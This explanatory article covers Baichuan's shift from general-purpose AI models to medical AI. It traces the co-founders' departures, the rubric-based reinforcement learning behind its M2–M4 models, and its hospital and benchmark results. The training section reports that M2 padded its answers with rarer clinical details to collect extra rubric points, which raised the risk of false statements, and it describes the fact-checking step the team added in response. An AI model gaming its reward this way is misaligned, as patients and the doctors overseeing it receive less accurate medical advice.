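Baichuan sold companies access to its models, and finance was an important market. On 31 October 2024 it introduced a package to help businesses adopt them. Two new models, Baichuan4-Turbo and the cheaper Baichuan4-Air, lowered the cost. People close to Wang told the press that he would not join the industry's price wars, but Air's price of 0.98 yuan per million tokens was very low.

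Baichuan also ran Baixiaoying for consumers and continued to release some models for free. One was Baichuan-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model released in October 2024 that could process text, images, video and sound. The company was developing medical products as well, and had signed an agreement with Beijing Children's Hospital in August 2024.

According to Baijing Lab, sales of access to the models brought in more than RMB 100 million in 2024, far less than the cost of training them. Baichuan depended on the money it had raised from investors to cover the difference. Turing Post reported that Wang saw no immediate financial danger and asked only that the commercial side avoid losses.

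## The turn to medicine, the co-founders' departures and Wang's present role, 2024–2026

In 2025 Wang gave up most of Baichuan's lines of business to concentrate on medicine. All five of his co-founders left between December 2024 and July 2026.

### The decision

Former employees told Baijing Lab that people at Baichuan were already arguing in 2024 about whether to keep building general-purpose models. Cost was a large part of the problem. By Elon Musk's estimate, OpenAI would need 30,000 to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train GPT-5, and the chips alone would cost more than US$700 million. That is about RMB 5 billion, as much as Baichuan's entire Series A. Someone who worked on model training at a large technology company said start-ups also feared they would match GPT-4 at great expense, only for OpenAI or a bigger rival to release a similar model for free.

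On 8 March 2025 DoNews carried reports that Baichuan was abandoning its work for business clients, would not train another general-purpose model and was going "all in" on medicine. Vice-presidents Deng Jiang, who ran the finance business, and Li Shizheng, who ran the medical business, left that month. ITBear's *百川智能联合创始人茹立云离职创业* (2026) links their exits to cuts and changes in both divisions.

Baichuan cut its medical division, Li's team, which had developed medical models and sold them to hospitals and drug companies. A separate division probably made little sense once the whole company was doing medicine.

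Wang confirmed the new direction in a letter to all staff in April 2025. Baijing Lab reported that he wrote that Baichuan was doing too many things and lacked focus, so it would scale back and concentrate on medical AI. The same month, he began a reorganisation that reduced the staff to at most 300 and removed layers of management, leaving just over ten people who reported to him.

He explained himself more fully to the press in May 2026, saying that his biggest mistake had been to start too many lines of business at once, because a young company could hardly afford general-purpose models, medicine and a sales operation together. This explains why he narrowed the business, but not why he kept medicine, which was a long way from making money. His own interests probably mattered, as his farewell letter at Sogou suggests. He had already said in January 2026 that AI in health care would probably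 mature later than other uses, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Founder Signals Possible 2027 IPO* (2026).

### The co-founders leave

| Left | Co-founder | Work at Baichuan | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Hong Tao | Sales and large business clients | Not reported |
| March 2025 | Jiao Ke | Consumer products | Founded an AI audio start-up |
| March 2025 | Chen Weipeng | Training of general-purpose models | Founded an AI start-up |
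| July 2025 | Xie Jian | Reinforcement learning and dialogue | Not reported |
| July 2026 (date of the report) | Ru Liyun | Co-president | President of HCR |

ITBear and Damo Finance's *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026) agree on all these dates. In July 2025, Jiao's new company launched Laifu, an app that works as a personal radio station with an AI presenter.

Reports of Ru's plans differ. ITBear reported that he would start a company working on large models and "world models", which simulate how an environment changes. On the same day, 中金在线's *慧辰股份双线发力AI赛道* (2026) reported that he had become president of HCR (慧辰股份), a Shanghai-listed company, and would lead its new business in AI applications and computing power. Baijing Lab and Damo Finance also report that he is at HCR. The HCR reports are more specific, but he could do both.

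The co-founders' departure dates and new jobs are reasonably well established, but the quarrel behind the departures is much less certain. Baijing Lab and Damo Finance both write that nearly all the co-founders opposed the turn to medicine, and Baijing Lab adds that Wang used his veto as chief executive to overrule them. "No one could talk Wang Xiaochuan round," a person close to him told Baijing Lab. Neither article quotes a co-founder, and Damo Finance gives no source for its claim.

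The timing also doesn't fit, because Baijing Lab describes the opposition as a response to the April 2025 letter, and Hong, Jiao and Chen had already left by then. The story makes more sense if the co-founders objected during the arguments of 2024. Hong, Jiao and Chen also had a simpler reason to leave, since Wang was about to cut the kinds of work they ran. Ru stayed for more than a year after the letter, so if he opposed the decision, he did not resign over it immediately.

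Ru's disagreement is the only one described in detail. According to Baijing Lab, he wanted Baichuan to concentrate on models that write code, and he spoke well of Anthropic publicly in early 2025, before the market for coding models grew rapidly.

### Coding and the stock market

Ru was right about coding. It became the first large commercial use of AI models, and companies that had kept improving general-purpose models benefited. Baijing Lab argues that this was the opportunity Baichuan really missed. Zhipu's revenue grew strongly as its models got better at coding. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) notes that Zhipu had already gone public by January 2026. MiniMax also listed. The contrast with Moonshot is sharpest. Investors valued Moonshot only slightly above Baichuan in July 2024, but two years later it was worth US$30 billion, ten times as much.

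A former employee told Baijing Lab that Baichuan had been one of the first Chinese model companies to prepare for a listing and had expected to go public in 2025 or 2026. The former employee also said that Baichuan's 2024 revenue was "far higher" than Zhipu's. The revenue claim needs caution because Baijing Lab gives a figure for Baichuan's sales of model access but none for Zhipu. Baichuan is also a private company that has not had to publish its accounts, so its side of the comparison rests on what insiders say.

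Wang does not dispute that coding was a success. In 2026 he credited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with a deep understanding of the technology and said events had proved him right. But he did not regret giving up competing in general-purpose models. He said in May that competing in them was one choice, and that even a glamorous listing would not have made him less anxious. Baijing Lab suspects he was consoling himself.

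Wang gave up the market his investors had paid for and put the whole company into medicine, a slower one, apparently against the advice of most of his partners. Some former employees call him conservative and think his years at Sogou left him unwilling to stake everything on one bet, but that description doesn't fit such a large bet very well. So far, the move has been less profitable than coding.

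Baijing Lab argues more convincingly that the best medical AI will eventually run on the strongest general-purpose models, and that hospitals will buy from whoever has them. Baichuan responds that extra medical training can still make a difference.

### How doctors' judgments train the models

Baichuan's medical models are called M1 to M4. M1 was trained for medicine from scratch, according to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), another team's paper on a medical model. Baichuan's researchers built M2 from Qwen2.5-32B, a free 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, as they explain in *Baichuan-M2* (2025). This avoided the most expensive stage of training, but it meant that Baichuan, which had set out to be "China's OpenAI", was now building on another company's model.

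They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to a question, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like the better ones. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check the result. A medical consultation seldom has one correct answer, so the team needed another way to score it:

1. Doctors set out the qualities to judge, such as accurate diagnosis, sensible questioning and empathy.
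2. A language model drafted possible marking criteria for each case.
3. Doctors chose the criteria that suited the case and gave each a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for things an answer should not do.
4. The team used language models to expand these examples into a larger set and trained a "rubrics generator" on it, which could write criteria for new cases.
5. During training, another language model checked each answer against each criterion.

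*Baichuan-M3* (2026) gives the formula that turns these checks into a score between 0 and 1:

R = (Σ wᵢaᵢ − N) / Σ|wᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the weight of a criterion, aᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and N is the sum of the negative weights. Subtracting N makes the worst possible answer score 0.

Suppose a patient complains of a tight chest and palpitations. An answer might be scored on three criteria: whether it asks if the pain spreads to the arm (+6), explains when to seek emergency care (+10) and blames anxiety before ruling out a heart problem (−8). An answer that asks about the arm but blames anxiety scores (6 − 8 + 8) / 24, or 0.25. An answer that does both good things and avoids the bad one scores 1. Training makes answers that score above the average for the same question more likely, and those that score below it less likely.

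To test the generator, the team compared its criteria with those that doctors had chosen for 100 cases, and found 92.7 percent agreement. This figure is fairly generous, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the matches and counted two criteria as matching if they assessed the same quality, even if they differed in detail. The test suggests that the generator's criteria cover the same kinds of things as doctors' criteria, but not that its marks are medically correct.

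The model also practised on simulated patients, who were based on anonymised medical records and had different personalities and social backgrounds. Some worried about cost and others held back information. The M3 team later found that more talkative simulated patients disrupted the consultations and made results hard to reproduce, so it switched to passive ones. In a quarter of the sessions, the model had to pick up a consultation partway through, after the patient interrupted with an anxious question.

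The scoring system had a more serious flaw. Once M2 met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain the last few points, which made false statements more likely. The team therefore added a second check for M3. One model splits an answer into single factual claims, then another searches clinical guidelines and similar sources and marks each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain.

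One answer can contain many claims, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims that look the same. This cuts searches by about 85 percent. But the system can also treat two claims as the same when they differ only in the dose of a drug, which is a dangerous error. The team describes a further step to filter out such errors.

### Test results

Baichuan relies heavily on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 medical conversations, scored against 48,562 criteria written by 262 doctors. M2 scored 34.7 on the test's 1,000 hardest questions, and M3 scored 44.4. The M3 team calls its result the best achieved, ahead of GPT-5.2, but the M2 paper reported a higher score, 46.2, for the older GPT-5. The two teams may have run the test differently.

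Baichuan launched M4 on 22 May 2026 and formally announced it with a Tsinghua research team a month later. Its main published results are these:

| Result | Who measured it | How |
|---|---|---|
| 68.6 on HealthBench, more than 10 points above GPT-5.5 | Reported by Baichuan | OpenAI's questions and doctors' criteria |
| Hallucination rate of 3.3% | Reported by Baichuan | The same measure for M4 and three rivals; no method given |
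| 95% agreement with specialists at Beijing Children's Hospital | No outside evaluator named; the hospital helped build the system | More than 40 consultations and ward rounds, and just over 100 cases |
| 91.7% correct diagnoses in children | No outside evaluator named | 60 real outpatient cases, also given to 12 doctors |

*百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (Yang Liang 杨亮, 2026) relays the HealthBench score from an announcement on the company's WeChat account. OpenAI wrote the test, so Baichuan could not choose easy questions. But Baichuan's training method since M2 closely resembles the test, because both reward answers for meeting a list of weighted criteria. The M2 team also used part of HealthBench to check one of its training choices. Some of M4's lead may therefore come from training on this kind of scoring. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the comparison.

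Baichuan called the model's hallucination rate of 3.3 percent the lowest in the industry. GPT-5.5 was close behind at 3.8 percent on the same measure, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 6.9 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 9.8 percent. But in January 2026 Baichuan had reported a lower rate, 2.6 percent, for M3 Plus, a version of its M3 model that cites its evidence. Either the newer model makes more false statements or, more likely, the company measured the two differently.

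The hospital figures come from TechWeb's *2026WAIC 百川智能首次展示M4在肿瘤、儿科等专科场景落地成果* (2026), a report on Baichuan's display at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. Baichuan and Beijing Children's Hospital built an "AI paediatrician" that now takes part in a joint clinic run by the hospital's president, Ni Xin. The 95 percent figure is the rate at which the system agreed with specialists. It doesn't show who was right when they disagreed, or whether the specialists had seen the system's answer before giving their own.

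The comparison with the 12 doctors is more informative because it measures correct diagnoses. The system diagnosed 55 of the 60 cases correctly (91.7 percent), while the doctors averaged 77.1 percent. But the doctors were residents and attending physicians, not the hospital's senior specialists. The sample was also small enough that, from chance alone, the system's true rate could be anywhere between about 82 and 96 percent.

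Baichuan has a similar project with the Cancer Hospital of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences. Baichuan reports that the system's advice matched expert panels' advice in 100 percent of cases covered by treatment guidelines and 94 percent of complex cases outside them. In July, 第一财经's *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026) described both hospital systems as being validated in real clinical settings.

### Baixiaoyi and the search for income

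Baichuan's main consumer product is Baixiaoyi (百小医), an "AI family doctor" released with M4. The company's similarly named 2024 assistant, Baixiaoying, was general-purpose. The Baixiaoyi app asks about symptoms, helps users prepare for appointments and explains doctors' instructions. A companion service inside WeChat keeps a record of each family member's conditions, medicines and test results, and looks for warning signs in ordinary conversation.

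In one of the company's examples, a user with foot pain answered ten rounds of questions from Baixiaoyi late at night. It identified gout as a possible cause, recommended a rheumatology clinic and produced a summary for the doctor, who confirmed the diagnosis. The example shows how the product is meant to work, but companies tend to choose successful cases.

According to Damo Finance, Wang wants patients to pay for extra services in the app, drug companies to pay for software that supports people taking their medicines, and hospitals to pay for help in attracting patients and bringing them back for follow-up visits. It is not clear that any of them will pay enough. 01.AI, Kai-Fu Lee's company, also retreated from large general-purpose models in 2025 and lost several co-founders. Lee has told his staff that it earned audited revenue of RMB 250 million that year, but Damo Finance has no comparable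 figure for Baichuan.

Baixiaoyi also has large competitors. One is Afu, a health assistant from Ant, an affiliate of Alibaba, which is a major investor in Baichuan. Another is Chunyu Doctor, in which Sogou had invested. Wang, who had seen at Sogou how much access to users could matter, says that Afu relies on its access to users, insurers and clinics, while Baichuan relies on better technology.

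### Wang's position now

Wang remains Baichuan's chief executive. On 13 January 2026 he told reporters that the company had RMB 3 billion in cash and could list as early as 2027, although it had not formally begun the process. The cash was more than half of what Baichuan had raised, by the lower estimate of that total. The smaller staff and the end of general-purpose training should make the money last longer. The company has not publicly updated the cash figure or the listing date since.

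Wang may already be widening the company's work again. In July 2026 Baijing Lab relayed a report that Baichuan was privately testing Nia Teams, a workplace platform where people and AI systems work together. The platform has no obvious connection with medicine, and releasing it would return Baichuan to the business market it left in 2025, though the test may not lead to a release.

He has also started to rebuild his management team. ITBear's *王小川引入新合伙人* (2026) reported on 1 September, citing unnamed industry insiders, that Dong Lu had joined as a partner in charge of marketing and fundraising. She was Wang's special assistant and head of marketing at Sogou from 2012 to 2019, a period that included its New York listing. She then became a vice-president of the car-trading company Dasouche, which listed on Nasdaq in June 2026. Her experience would be useful if Wang takes Baichuan public.

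NetEase's *百川医疗增强大模型正式接入“山东省医疗健康人工智能服务平台”* (2026) reports that Baichuan signed its latest agreement, a partnership with the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, on 27 November 2026. M4 now runs on the centre's computers as part of Shandong province's health AI platform, and Baixiaoyi and a workstation for doctors will follow. The centre had earlier helped develop a test of how well models trace medical claims to their evidence, and M4 came first on it. That result is closer to an outside evaluation than most of Baichuan's, although the centre has since become a partner. The article does not give the agreement's price or the number of hospitals using the system.
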